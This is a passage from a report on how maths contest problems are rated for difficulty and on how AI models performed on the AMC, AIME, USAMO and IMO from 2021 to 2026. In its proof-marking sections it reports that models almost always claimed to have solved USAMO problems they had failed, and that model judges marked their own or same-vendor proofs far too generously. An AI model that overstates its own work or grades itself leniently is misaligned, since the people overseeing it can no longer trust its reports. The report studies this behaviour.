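Here c is the chance of getting the answer right without being able to solve the problem. With c = 0.2 for five options, a solve rate of 23.4% on question 8 of the 2010 AMC 8 means that only about 4% of students really solved it. Allowing for guessing raises the question's difficulty relative to the typical student from 1.2 units to 3.1. But c cannot be 0.2 for every problem, because the model would then never produce a solve rate below 20%, and rates on the last questions of the AMC 10 and AMC 12 are often far lower. Ding and colleagues therefore gave each problem its own c. A single percentage cannot determine both c and the difficulty, so the estimates must depend partly on the assumptions used in the fit.

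The comparison between contests also rests on assumptions. Hardly any student appears twice in the data, so Ding and colleagues assumed that the students who take a given contest are equally able every year. They then used the AoPS ratings as a reference to combine the contests. The order of problems within a contest therefore comes from students' results, but the difference in difficulty between, say, the AMC 10 and HMMT presumably depends heavily on the experts' ratings.

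The *Easy2Hard Bench* data are public on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets. The estimated ratings run from 0.76 to 6.63 before they are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Two problems show how the ratings adjust for differences between groups of contestants. Only 3.9% of students solved a late AMC 10 problem that comes down to counting the numbers that divide 999 or 1000, and its estimated rating is 2.65. An HMMT February problem had a solve rate of 7.6%, nearly twice as high, but its estimated rating is 5.66 because HMMT attracts much stronger contestants. The HMMT problem comes from the Guts round, in which students compete as teams, so its solve rate counts teams rather than individual students.

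Each row also has a lower and an upper rating, which appear to come from the AoPS scale. The HMMT problem's estimate lies within its range of 4 to 6.5. The AMC problem's estimate has a stated uncertainty of about 0.5 but is well below its range of 3.5 to 4.5, which suggests that the problem was easier in practice than the experts judged.

Ding and colleagues saw no need to verify the contest ratings further, because the ratings came from real results. But they compared four sample problems with the AoPS ratings and found the same order. In the problem at the easy end, Cagney frosts a cupcake every 20 seconds and Lacey every 30, and the student has to work out how many they frost together in 5 minutes. (They frost 3 + 2 = 5 a minute, so the answer is 25.) The problem at the hard end asks for the largest possible number of different integers in a 16 × 16 table with at most four different integers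 in any row or column. Most people would agree on which is harder, so the comparison is weak evidence for the finer distinctions, especially as the AoPS ratings had already helped to set the scale.

The team then tested six leading models of early 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the contest problems, all six became less accurate as the estimated difficulty rose, and these three had similar accuracy. But on the collection's chess puzzles, Claude 3 Opus did better on some of the harder ones. Ding and colleagues took the general decline as confirmation of their ratings. The decline does show that the ratings are broadly right, but almost any scale that rated the cupcake problem easier than HMMT problems would have produced one.

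In a somewhat more informative experiment, Ding and colleagues divided the contest problems into seven bins by difficulty and trained a separate copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on each. The copies improved most on problems about as hard as the ones they had trained on, which suggests that the ratings captured something that affected the model's learning too. Copies trained on the hardest problems generalised worse than a copy trained on a mixture.

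### Elo-style ratings from practice attempts

An online platform can collect results from many contests without waiting for anyone to publish them. Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician and former coach of the American IMO team, runs one called LIVE, where students practise on old AMC and AIME problems. Its *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* uses these attempts to rate each problem with a system similar to the Elo ratings used in chess.

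Such a system treats each attempt as a game between the student and the problem. If both are rated 1600, the student has an even chance, and a success raises the student's rating and lowers the problem's, perhaps by 10 points each. Under the chess formula, a student rated 2000 would be expected to solve the same problem about 91% of the time, so a success would move each rating by less than 2 points. After many attempts, the ratings settle near values that predict the results.

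The chess formula has the same shape as the one-parameter IRT model but a different unit. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one IRT unit equals about 174 points. Unlike IRT estimates, Elo ratings change after every attempt, so they can account for students who improve as they practise.

The site's archive contains 4,510 rated problems. The median lies between 1400 and 1600, and 202 problems have ratings of 3000 or more:

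| Rating | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| 200–1000 | 776 |
| 1000–1600 | 1,642 |
| 1600–2200 | 1,112 |
| 2200–3000 | 778 |
| 3000–3800 | 202 |

The same users can try AMC 8 questions and AIME problems, so their attempts allow a comparison of difficulty across contests without the AoPS ratings. But people who use a practice site are not typical contestants. They can choose what to try, and some will have seen a problem before, so a widely studied AIME problem could get a rating that is too low.

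### Levels in MATH, HARP and Omni-MATH

Most researchers who test AI models use none of these estimates. They use the difficulty labels that come with a dataset, and the labels are not interchangeable:

| Dataset | Problems | Labels | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,500 | 1 to 5 | Difficulty within a subject, following AoPS |
| HARP | 5,409 | 1 to 6 | AoPS ratings |
| *Omni-MATH* | 4,428 | 1 to 10, in steps as small as 0.25 | AoPS ratings, with GPT-4o filling the gaps |
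| Easy2Hard-Bench (contest part) | 3,975 | 0 to 1, continuous | Human results, with AoPS ratings as a reference |

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) rates problems within each of seven subjects, from level 1 for the subject's easiest to level 5 for its hardest. A level 5 problem in prealgebra can therefore be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. The first few AMC 8 questions are often at level 1. AIME problems are all at level 5, though they range from 2 to 6 on the AoPS scale.

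This hardly mattered at the time, because the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored only 3.0% to 6.9% overall and at most about 15% on level 1. They also gave 20 random problems to a few university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A student who had reached the USAMO several times got 18, as did a three-time IMO gold medallist, whose only mistakes were slips in arithmetic. The test was too easy to show a difference between the USAMO contestant and the IMO champion.

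As models improved, researchers began to report the top level of MATH separately. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* consists of the 1,324 level 5 problems in the MATH test set, about a quarter of the total. The top of the MATH scale is still fairly low. HARP (Human Annotated Reasoning Problems) covers the American contests from the predecessors of the AMC up to the USAMO, and its developers found that problems at MATH level 5 are often only at HARP level 3. This is probably because MATH level 5 includes the hardest problems in easy subjects, while HARP's levels follow the AoPS ratings of the contests.

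In 2024, the choice of scale greatly affected how models compared. On MATH as a whole, OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro looked nearly equal, scoring 90.0% and 86.5%. On the 197 problems at HARP's hardest level, o1-mini scored 41.1% (about 81 problems) and Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.6% (about 19), a gap far too large to be due to chance. HARP also retains the answer options for 4,110 problems, so its developers could test models with and without them.

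*Omni-MATH* covers harder contests and leaves out the AMC and AIME. For contests on the AoPS page, its developers copied the rating. For the others, they used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model in 2024, to rate each problem, and gave it the AoPS ratings with examples. The prompt also included the problem's solution and the name of its contest, so the rating could have reflected the contest's reputation rather than the difficulty of the problem itself.

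The accuracy of GPT-4o and o1-mini at each level, in percent, shows where the labels were useful:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 71 | 51 | 33 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 22 | 16 | 13 |
| o1-mini | 88 | 82 | 80 | 73 | 58 | 51 | 47 | 45 | 45 | 13 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini were equally accurate at level 1, and the gap between them was widest at levels 4 and 5. But GPT-4o did slightly better at level 8 than at level 5, and o1-mini lost only about 6 points between levels 6 and 9. The sharp drop at level 10 means little because that level has only 16 problems, and each model solved two. The o1-mini scores are probably too low because the developers limited its output to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word), which is not much for a model that reasons before it answers.

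*Omni-MATH* uses a trend measure to argue that its difficulty labels are sound. The measure adds up the falls in accuracy from each of four broad difficulty bands to the next and subtracts twice any rise. It was positive for every model, but one large fall is enough to make it positive. DeepSeekMATH-7B, a small open model, went from 49% in the easiest band to 9%, then up to 11% and down to 8%. Its result supports separating easy problems from the rest, but is almost no evidence for the order of the harder ones.

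Researchers now also use models to label problems that have no contest history. The prompt in *Closing the Data Loop* asks for a single integer from 1 to 10 and forbids any explanation. The one in *Less is More Tokens* also defines the levels mainly by position in a contest, which is hard to apply to a new problem that has no position. Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate pairs of questions from two other test sets, on school science and common sense. The model's order matched their IRT estimates for about 60% of the pairs, compared with about 73% for a majority of human judges and 50% expected by chance. They concluded that it was not a very reliable substitute for human judgement. Contest problems may be easier to rate, and newer models may be better at it, but labels produced this way still need to be checked against people's results.

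Some labels also describe a different task from the one models are given. *Omni-MATH* excludes proof problems because they are hard to mark, but the AoPS ratings for the IMO refer to contests in which students have to write proofs. The remaining IMO problems keep those ratings, even though a model can get the answers right without a complete argument.

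## How the task changes from multiple choice to proof

Ratings and solve rates describe a problem's difficulty with a single number, but the task also changes from contest to contest. Students choose one of five options on the AMC, produce a whole number on the AIME, and write a complete proof at the USAMO and IMO. A model's score may therefore fall sharply from one contest to the next because the problems are harder or because the model is bad at the new task.

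### From five options to a whole number

Answer choices help even a solver who never guesses. A student can substitute each one into the equation, rule some out with a rough estimate, or notice a mistake because the result isn't one of the choices.

In *HARP*, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) measured how much the answer options help a model. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the same 3,797 problems with and without the options, after excluding problems that make no sense without them, such as those asking which of the following is largest. The last column of the table shows the score Gemini would get if it solved the same share of problems as it did without the options and guessed at random on the rest. Overall, that is 64.2 + 0.2 × 35.8 = 71.4%.

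| HARP level | Without options | With options | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 83.8% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 77.1% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 64.0% | 50.6% |
| All | 64.2% | 80.0% | 71.4% |

Guessing explains less than half of the gain. Adding options also helped Gemini more than lowering the difficulty by one level. It did better on level 4 problems with options than on level 3 problems without them, and the same pattern holds at lower levels.

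Yue and colleagues then shuffled the options into five different orders. Gemini's accuracy stayed between 79.3% and 80.5%. A blind guesser gets a problem right in all five orders only once in 3,125 tries, so counting just the problems that Gemini got right every time removes nearly all blind guesses. Accuracy was lower on this stricter count, especially at the higher levels, so some of the right choices had been lucky. It was still higher than without options. The stricter count can still include educated guesses, because a model that rules out three options and always prefers the same one of the remaining two will be right in all five orders about half the time.

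In a control run, Gemini had to choose an answer letter without seeing the options. It was right 19.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing, so it had evidently not memorised the answer letters.

The AIME has no answer options, but students still know that the answer must be a whole number. In one AIME problem from HARP, the area of a region has the form aπ + √b, and the student has to find a + b. Gemini got an area of 9√3/2, which would make a zero and b equal to 243/4. Its response stated that b had to be an integer, then repeated "a + b = 0 + 243/4" until it reached the output limit. A good student would have seen from the fraction that something was wrong and gone back to look for the mistake.

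Marking only the answer also hides how a model reached it. Unlike nearly every other model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly higher on HARP's hardest level (38.1%) than on the level two below it (34.1%). Yue and colleagues read its solutions and found that some got calculations wrong or skipped them, then switched to the right answer without explanation. They suspect the model had seen the answers in training. A marker grading these solutions as proofs would have given them little or no credit.

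### The 2025 USAMO

In March 2025 the MathArena team tested how models perform when they have to justify their answers, giving them the six USAMO problems within hours of their release (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*). The team eventually tested 11 models, each of which tried every problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions. In the prompt, the team asked for every step of the proof and warned that stating the result would not be enough.

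Four people who had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one marked the solutions. They practised on three problems from the 2024 USAMO, and two of them then marked each 2025 solution. The markers checked solutions from the AoPS forums, and the team based its marking schemes on these. The first models' solutions were anonymous, but those from five models added later were not fully anonymous.

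These are the average points over four attempts, rounded:

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Other four (of 28) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
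| xAI Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Google Flash-Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Alibaba QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

All six models in the first round of marking scored under 5%. The bottom seven models in the table produced 168 solutions in total, and only one, an attempt by Grok 3 at problem 1, earned full marks.

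The leading models already matched the best students on the AIME. *MathArena* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the contests it covers, and Petrov and colleagues considered the AIME close to saturation based on the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. On the USAMO, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and o4-mini scored 19%.

The markers recorded the first serious error in each failed solution. Most were logical errors, such as an unjustified step or a conclusion that didn't follow. Claude 3.7, for instance, proved a claim for a single index and then used it for all indices. o3-mini often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. Many solutions also failed because the model took a hopeless approach, usually the same one in all four attempts. Arithmetic errors were rarely the cause, except for the original DeepSeek-R1.

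Students who can't solve an olympiad problem generally know it, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. The markers noted two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at problem 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to cite theorems that the markers could not find anywhere, and did so in all four of its attempts at problem 6.

Some of the faults look like habits from training on final-answer problems. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which the models must put in a box so that a program can find them. Many models boxed an answer on USAMO problems that only asked for a proof. They also tested a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but doesn't prove it.

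Problem 5 shows how far apart the two tasks can be. It asks for which positive integers k the expression

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k)/(n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3. This gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it is a whole number exactly when k is even. Odd values of k are therefore impossible, and "all even k" is an easy guess and also the correct answer. The hard part is proving that even values work for every n. On a final-answer contest, a few minutes of experimenting would have earned full credit. At the USAMO, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition and then put only the number 2 in its box.

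### The 2026 USAMO

On the 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, or about 40 points out of 42. GPT-5.5, released the following month, reached 98.2%. The other models were far behind, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4%, the open model DeepSeek-v4-Pro at 60.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the best model released before the 2025 contest had scored just under 5% on that year's paper. The team trusts such contests to show the field's progress but not to rank individual models, because each has only six problems.

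The team's remarks on the 2026 proofs are mostly about presentation, which would have mattered little in 2025. The markers found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with clear lemmas and sections. Proofs from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B were often too short and left out important details, a milder form of the earlier tendency to call steps trivial. GLM 5, another open Chinese model, wrote long paragraphs that made its arguments hard to follow.

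In 2025, all nine correct solutions to the geometry problem relied on heavy algebra, and none used a geometric idea. In 2026, many models again filled pages with calculations on the two geometry problems. Such a proof can earn full marks but takes a long time to check.

### How people mark proofs

At the IMO, the marking scheme settles most grading questions in advance. vEnhance, who has worked as a coordinator, compares the job to customer service. In several meetings, the work was mostly explaining to team leaders how the scheme defined two of its items. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues point out that without a clear scheme, partial credit becomes very subjective and inconsistent.

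Experts differ even when they use a marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors, each meant to lower the mark by a certain number of points. Two experts then marked the 48 resulting proofs. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

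Differences between two teams of markers can be much larger. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad tests from Google DeepMind that includes the 2025 USAMO. Experts in that study gave o3 52% on the USAMO, whereas Petrov and colleagues had given it 22%. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30% in the earlier study, where it averaged full marks on problem 1, but zero in the later one. The models' answers vary from run to run and the two teams used different prompts and guidelines, so strictness may not be the main cause. Still, a model's USAMO percentage means little unless the reader knows who marked it and how many attempts they saw.

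Knowing that a machine wrote a proof may also influence the graders. When Dekoninck and colleagues entered models in two university contests in 2025, the Putnam graders knew which solutions came from AI, but the organisers of the Hungarian Miklós Schweitzer contest didn't tell their graders.

### Model judges and formal checking

Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using models instead, with very poor results at first. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution and asked them to mark the 2025 proofs. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, where the human markers had given 0.9. Claude 3.7 overmarked by a similar amount. o4-mini came closer to the human marks overall but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models. For example, it gave o1-pro 12.8 points, where the human markers had given 1.2.

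For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. A model first rewrote all the proofs in a uniform style to reduce the effect of presentation on the marks. The judges could run code to check calculations. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted, because model judges tend to mark too high. If the marks were further apart, each judge read the others' reports and marked again. People then reviewed every solution.

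For the three models with published scores from each judge, the jury's totals were within a percentage point of the final human totals. Single judges were less reliable. Human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, as did GPT-5.4, but Claude itself gave them 58.9% and Gemini gave them 66.1%, eight points out of 42 above the human score. However, the reviewers had read the jury's explanations before deciding. On the two geometry problems, they also assumed that the jury had found every error and mainly checked that it had penalised errors consistently, so a mistake that all three judges missed there would have counted as agreement.

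Ospanov and colleagues got much less encouraging results with their planted errors. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, no ordinary model judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the experts. Without the solution and scheme, the highest kappa was 0.53, since the judge then had to solve the problem as well as mark it. Planted errors may be harder to spot than natural ones because everything around them comes from a correct proof, but a strong model's mistakes may also be surrounded by correct work.

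An automatic judge can be good enough to rank models and still be a poor guide to whether a particular proof is correct. In IMO-Bench, a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 14 models average scores that correlated at 0.93 or higher with the human averages. When models had to sort individual proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, the best was right only 54% of the time. The models sorting proofs had no reference solution, which made the task harder, but averaging over 30 problems also hides many errors in individual marks. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed large logical errors and sometimes marked down correct solutions for being unusual.

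Some researchers ask judges only whether a proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) sets the pass mark at 6 out of 7 and combines three cheap models by majority vote. Their biases should partly cancel, since Google's Gemma is too generous and DeepSeek-V4-Flash too strict. The DeepSeek model was also the strict one in the study by Ospanov and colleagues, marking proofs more than half a point too low on average.

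Models that judge proofs now also help write them. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) checked its own attempts with a panel of model verifiers and submitted only proofs that passed. The official IMO graders gave its proofs 30 points out of 42. A separate model jury mostly agreed with the system's internal verifier, though two models can easily miss the same errors.

With Lean, a programming language for mathematics, no one has to judge whether a proof is valid. The model writes the proof as code, and a small trusted program checks each step. But someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Proofs in Lean also get no partial credit, and Petrov and colleagues point out that a small slip can make an otherwise valid proof fail. The model must also be able to write Lean, a skill students don't need at the USAMO. Dekoninck and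 colleagues note that models are considerably worse at writing proofs in Lean than in ordinary prose, and that some systems built for Lean cost over $50 per problem.

### Olympiad problems with short answers

Another way to avoid marking proofs is to rewrite the problems. IMO-Bench includes 400 olympiad problems with short answers that a program or model can check. RIMO, another 2025 benchmark, includes past IMO problems, each rewritten to have a single whole-number answer, as on the AIME.

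Sometimes the rewritten problem differs little from the original, because the original already required a value. But one of the IMO-Bench problems is based on one from a 2024 American team selection test that ended with "Prove that ∠AXP = 45°". The new version renames the points and requires the solver to find the angle in degrees and divide it by 3. Someone could draw an accurate figure, measure the angle and answer 15 without proving anything.

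Another example is a 2005 selection problem whose answer can be found with only half of the proof. It concerns 2n sets, each with m elements taken from the numbers 1 to mn. Any two sets share at most one number, every number is in exactly two sets, and students have to find the largest possible m. Each number belongs to a different pair of sets, and there are n(2n − 1) pairs, so mn is at most n(2n − 1) and m is at most 2n − 1. A full solution must also show that such sets exist when m = 2n − 1. The IMO-Bench version fixes n at 25 and adds an irrelevant function as a distraction. The answer is 49, and a model can get it from the upper bound without checking that the sets exist.

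IMO-Bench also has 60 problems that require proofs, so it is possible to compare the same models on both tasks. The proof columns give the percentage of points awarded by human experts:

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
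| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

o4-mini beat o3 by 7 points on short answers and lost to it by 17 on the basic proofs. A ranking based on final answers would have put them in the wrong order for anyone who needed proofs.

### Why scores fell between the AIME and the USAMO

These results help separate the two explanations for the collapse in 2025. The basic proof problems go up to the level of IMO problems 2 and 5, while 115 of the 400 short-answer problems are at the level of problems 3 and 6 or beyond. The basic proofs should therefore have been no harder than the short-answer problems, and they allowed partial credit. Yet o4-mini scored 30 points lower on them, DeepSeek-R1 32 points lower and Grok 4 26 points lower. This drop is hard to explain except by the demand for a proof. All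 three lost another 25 to 28 points on the advanced set, which also required proofs but had harder problems. For o3 and GPT-5, the first drop was only 6 or 7 points and the second more than 30, so difficulty mattered much more for them than the demand for a proof. The sets contain different problems, so these comparisons separate the two effects only roughly.

The USAMO scores fit this picture. The expert scale puts the easier opening problems of the USAMO level with the last two on the AIME, but none of the first six models averaged more than 1.5 points on problem 1. That alone doesn't prove that they lacked a skill, because a model can score 26 out of 30 on the two AIME papers and still miss the last two problems on both. The improvement in DeepSeek-R1 is more telling. Its average on problem 1 rose from 0.5 to 7.0 between the original version and the one released in May, while it still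 got nothing on problems 2, 3 and 5. (The May version came out after the contest, so it could have seen solutions.)

Problem 3 was too hard for the models. It describes a game between Alice and Bob, and most models argued that Bob wins when in fact Alice does, so they would also have failed it in a contest that grades only final answers. On problem 5, the answer was easy to find but hard to prove.

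So the gap had both causes. Training had rewarded right answers but not the arguments behind them, which lowered the models' scores most on the problems they could otherwise solve. They would have scored badly on most of the other problems in any format.

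## What AI systems have solved at each level, 2021 to 2026

### Epoch AI's combined scale

Epoch AI published its chart of AI progress in 2025. It used the AoPS ratings for the AIME and converted Chen's finer MOHS ratings for the USAMO and IMO into AoPS levels:

| Problems | Level |
|---|---|
| AIME problems 1 to 3 | 2 |
| AIME problems 4 to 6 | 3 |
| AIME problems 7 to 10 | 4 |
| AIME problems 11 to 13 | 5 |
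| AIME problems 14 and 15 | 6 |
| USAMO or IMO problems that Chen rates 5 to 15 | 7 |
| USAMO or IMO problems that Chen rates 20 to 35 | 8 |
| USAMO or IMO problems that Chen rates 40 to 50 | 9 |

Epoch AI left out level 1, because researchers no longer test models on contests that easy, and level 10, which AoPS reserves for historically hard problems. The conversion seems reasonable, since Epoch AI's level is within one point of the AoPS rating for all eight problems that have both an AoPS and a MOHS rating.

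The AoPS Wiki puts the easier opening problems of the USAMO and IMO at 6, the same level as the last two AIME problems. Epoch AI removes this overlap by putting all olympiad problems at 7 or above, so they rank above every AIME problem by construction. The step from 6 to 7 is also where the task changes from finding an answer to writing a proof, so a drop in accuracy there could come from the harder problems or from the change in task.

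To limit contamination, Epoch AI used only contests from 2025. Most of the results came from MathArena. Epoch AI ran one older model, o1-mini, itself and added the announced IMO scores of unreleased experimental systems.

| Level | Problems in the data | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 26 | Several models above 95% at every level |
| 6 | 4 | GPT-5 at 69% |
| 7 | 5 | Each solved at least once; experimental systems solved all three from the IMO |
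| 8 | 4 | Experimental systems solved both from the IMO; xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy solved both from the USAMO |
| 9 | 2 | None solved |

The upper rows are based on very little data. GPT-5's 69% at level 6 corresponds to 11 successes in 16 attempts, since MathArena ran each of the four problems four times. Epoch AI checked this figure against the harder half of an HMMT contest, 15 problems that AoPS rates 5.5 to 6. GPT-5 scored 78% on them and solved all but one at least once.

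At level 9, the highest score any model got on the USAMO problem was half a point out of 7, which o3-mini earned for a largely incomplete solution. Epoch AI wanted evidence from more than two problems, so it gave the public version of Google's Deep Think two 2024 IMO problems whose answers are easy to check. That version is weaker than the one Google used at the IMO (it scored 61% on the 2025 problems, against 83%), so Epoch AI let it try each problem ten times, and it failed every time.

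One of those two problems was a level 8, a level that had looked nearly saturated in the data. If Deep Think had even a one-in-four chance of solving it on each attempt, it would fail ten times in a row only about 6% of the time. So either the public version was much weaker than the IMO one, or problems with the same rating differ a good deal in how hard they are for a model, and probably both are true.

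### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The chart covers a single year of contests. Scores from each contest as it came along give a longer, if less uniform, record:

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH | Best model in the original tests | 6.9% |
| March 2023 | AMC 10 and AMC 12 | GPT-4 | 30 and 60 out of 150 |
| July 2024 | IMO 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 out of 42 |
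| September 2024 | AIME 2024 | o1 | 74% |
| March 2025 | USAMO 2025 | Best of the first six models tested | Under 5% |
| July 2025 | IMO 2025 | Experimental systems from Google and OpenAI | 35 out of 42 |
| February 2026 | AIME 2026 I | Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.3% |
| Spring 2026 | USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95.2% |
| July 2026 | IMO 2026 | RedNote's and Huawei's systems | 42 out of 42 |

In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model scored 30 points on the AMC 10, the average a student would get by guessing blindly on all 25 questions. A blank paper earns 37.5. GPT-4 did better on the AMC 12, which is supposed to be harder, but the difference amounts to only five questions.

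Eighteen months later, o1 averaged 74% on the AIME in single attempts and 83% by majority vote over 64 samples. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports 12% on the same exam for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model. The only other change in the table that happened as fast on a test of the same kind was the USAMO's, a year and a half later.

Google DeepMind achieved a silver-medal result at the 2024 IMO two months before o1's AIME score, when general-purpose models still failed most AIME problems, so the table does not show a steady climb from one contest to the next. DeepMind used two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean after people had translated the problems into that language, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems completely and, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, finished one point below the gold cutoff.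 They took two to three days, while students have nine hours.

The 2025 systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. According to Dawn, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed Google's 35 points and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. Google's system solved the five problems that were fairly easy by IMO standards.

By early 2026 the AIME could no longer rank the leading models. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I*, a page that tracks published scores, lists six models from February, ranging from Claude Opus 4.5 at 93.3% to Gemini 3 Pro at 90.6%. Each of the 15 problems is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the gap between first and last is less than half a problem. The scores also imply some success at level 6, because a model that always solved the first thirteen problems and never solved the last two would score only 86.7%.

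### The 2026 IMO

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July, and seven of the 666 contestants scored 42. Within days, the Chinese companies RedNote (which runs the social network known in China as Xiaohongshu) and Huawei announced that their systems, dots-note-3.0 and Celia respectively, had also scored 42.

GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports RedNote's description of the rules, under which companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, had to submit within a time limit and could not let a person intervene. The IMO's organisers then graded the solutions. These rules prevented a company from choosing a lenient marker or picking the best of many graded attempts. The rules are less specific about computing resources. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports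 that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three models in its family, but a light model can still use a lot of computing power if it makes thousands of attempts.

Nvidia's Nemotron system, another official entry and the subject of *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, scored only 30, one point above the gold cutoff. It solved four problems completely but earned only one point each on problems 3 and 6. Both 30 and 42 count as gold, although the system that scored 42 solved two more problems. Companies choose whether to announce their scores, so bad results may have gone unreported.

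Anthropic ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 and published the result in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. The model had no tools and no surrounding software to organise its work. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem, each using at most 256,000 tokens. A solution counted as correct only if all three model judges accepted it, and they accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

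Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had graded its own proofs too leniently on that year's USAMO. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had graded more leniently still. Requiring all three to agree helps, but the human marks are better evidence. They cover six solutions, which is enough for a score of 42, but the claim that the model solves these problems every time depends mostly on the AI judges. Solving a problem in four out of four attempts is also weak evidence for that claim, because a model that solves it half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

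*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.6 that solved all six IMO problems in Lean under an all-or-nothing rule. It used Lean versions of the problems written by Axiom Math, a startup that builds mathematical AI. The same system solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from the Putnam, the main American university contest. Its IMO result is in one way stricter than an official 42, because Lean rejects gaps that a human grader might miss, but it is valid only if Axiom Math translated the problems faithfully.

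Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, informally tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI on the problems and reported a score of 42 for all four, which GMA News also reported. Das's post is weak evidence on its own, but a more careful study found similar results for two of the companies. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the problems in two set-ups each. Fable 5 scored 42 both times, and Sol scored 40 and 42. A model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

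Each of these results has a different weakness. Official graders, paid experts, former medallists and a proof checker have all accepted complete sets of solutions, which came from models developed by RedNote, Huawei, Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, the results make it hard to doubt that the best systems of July 2026 could solve the whole paper.

### Whether a system has solved a level 9 problem

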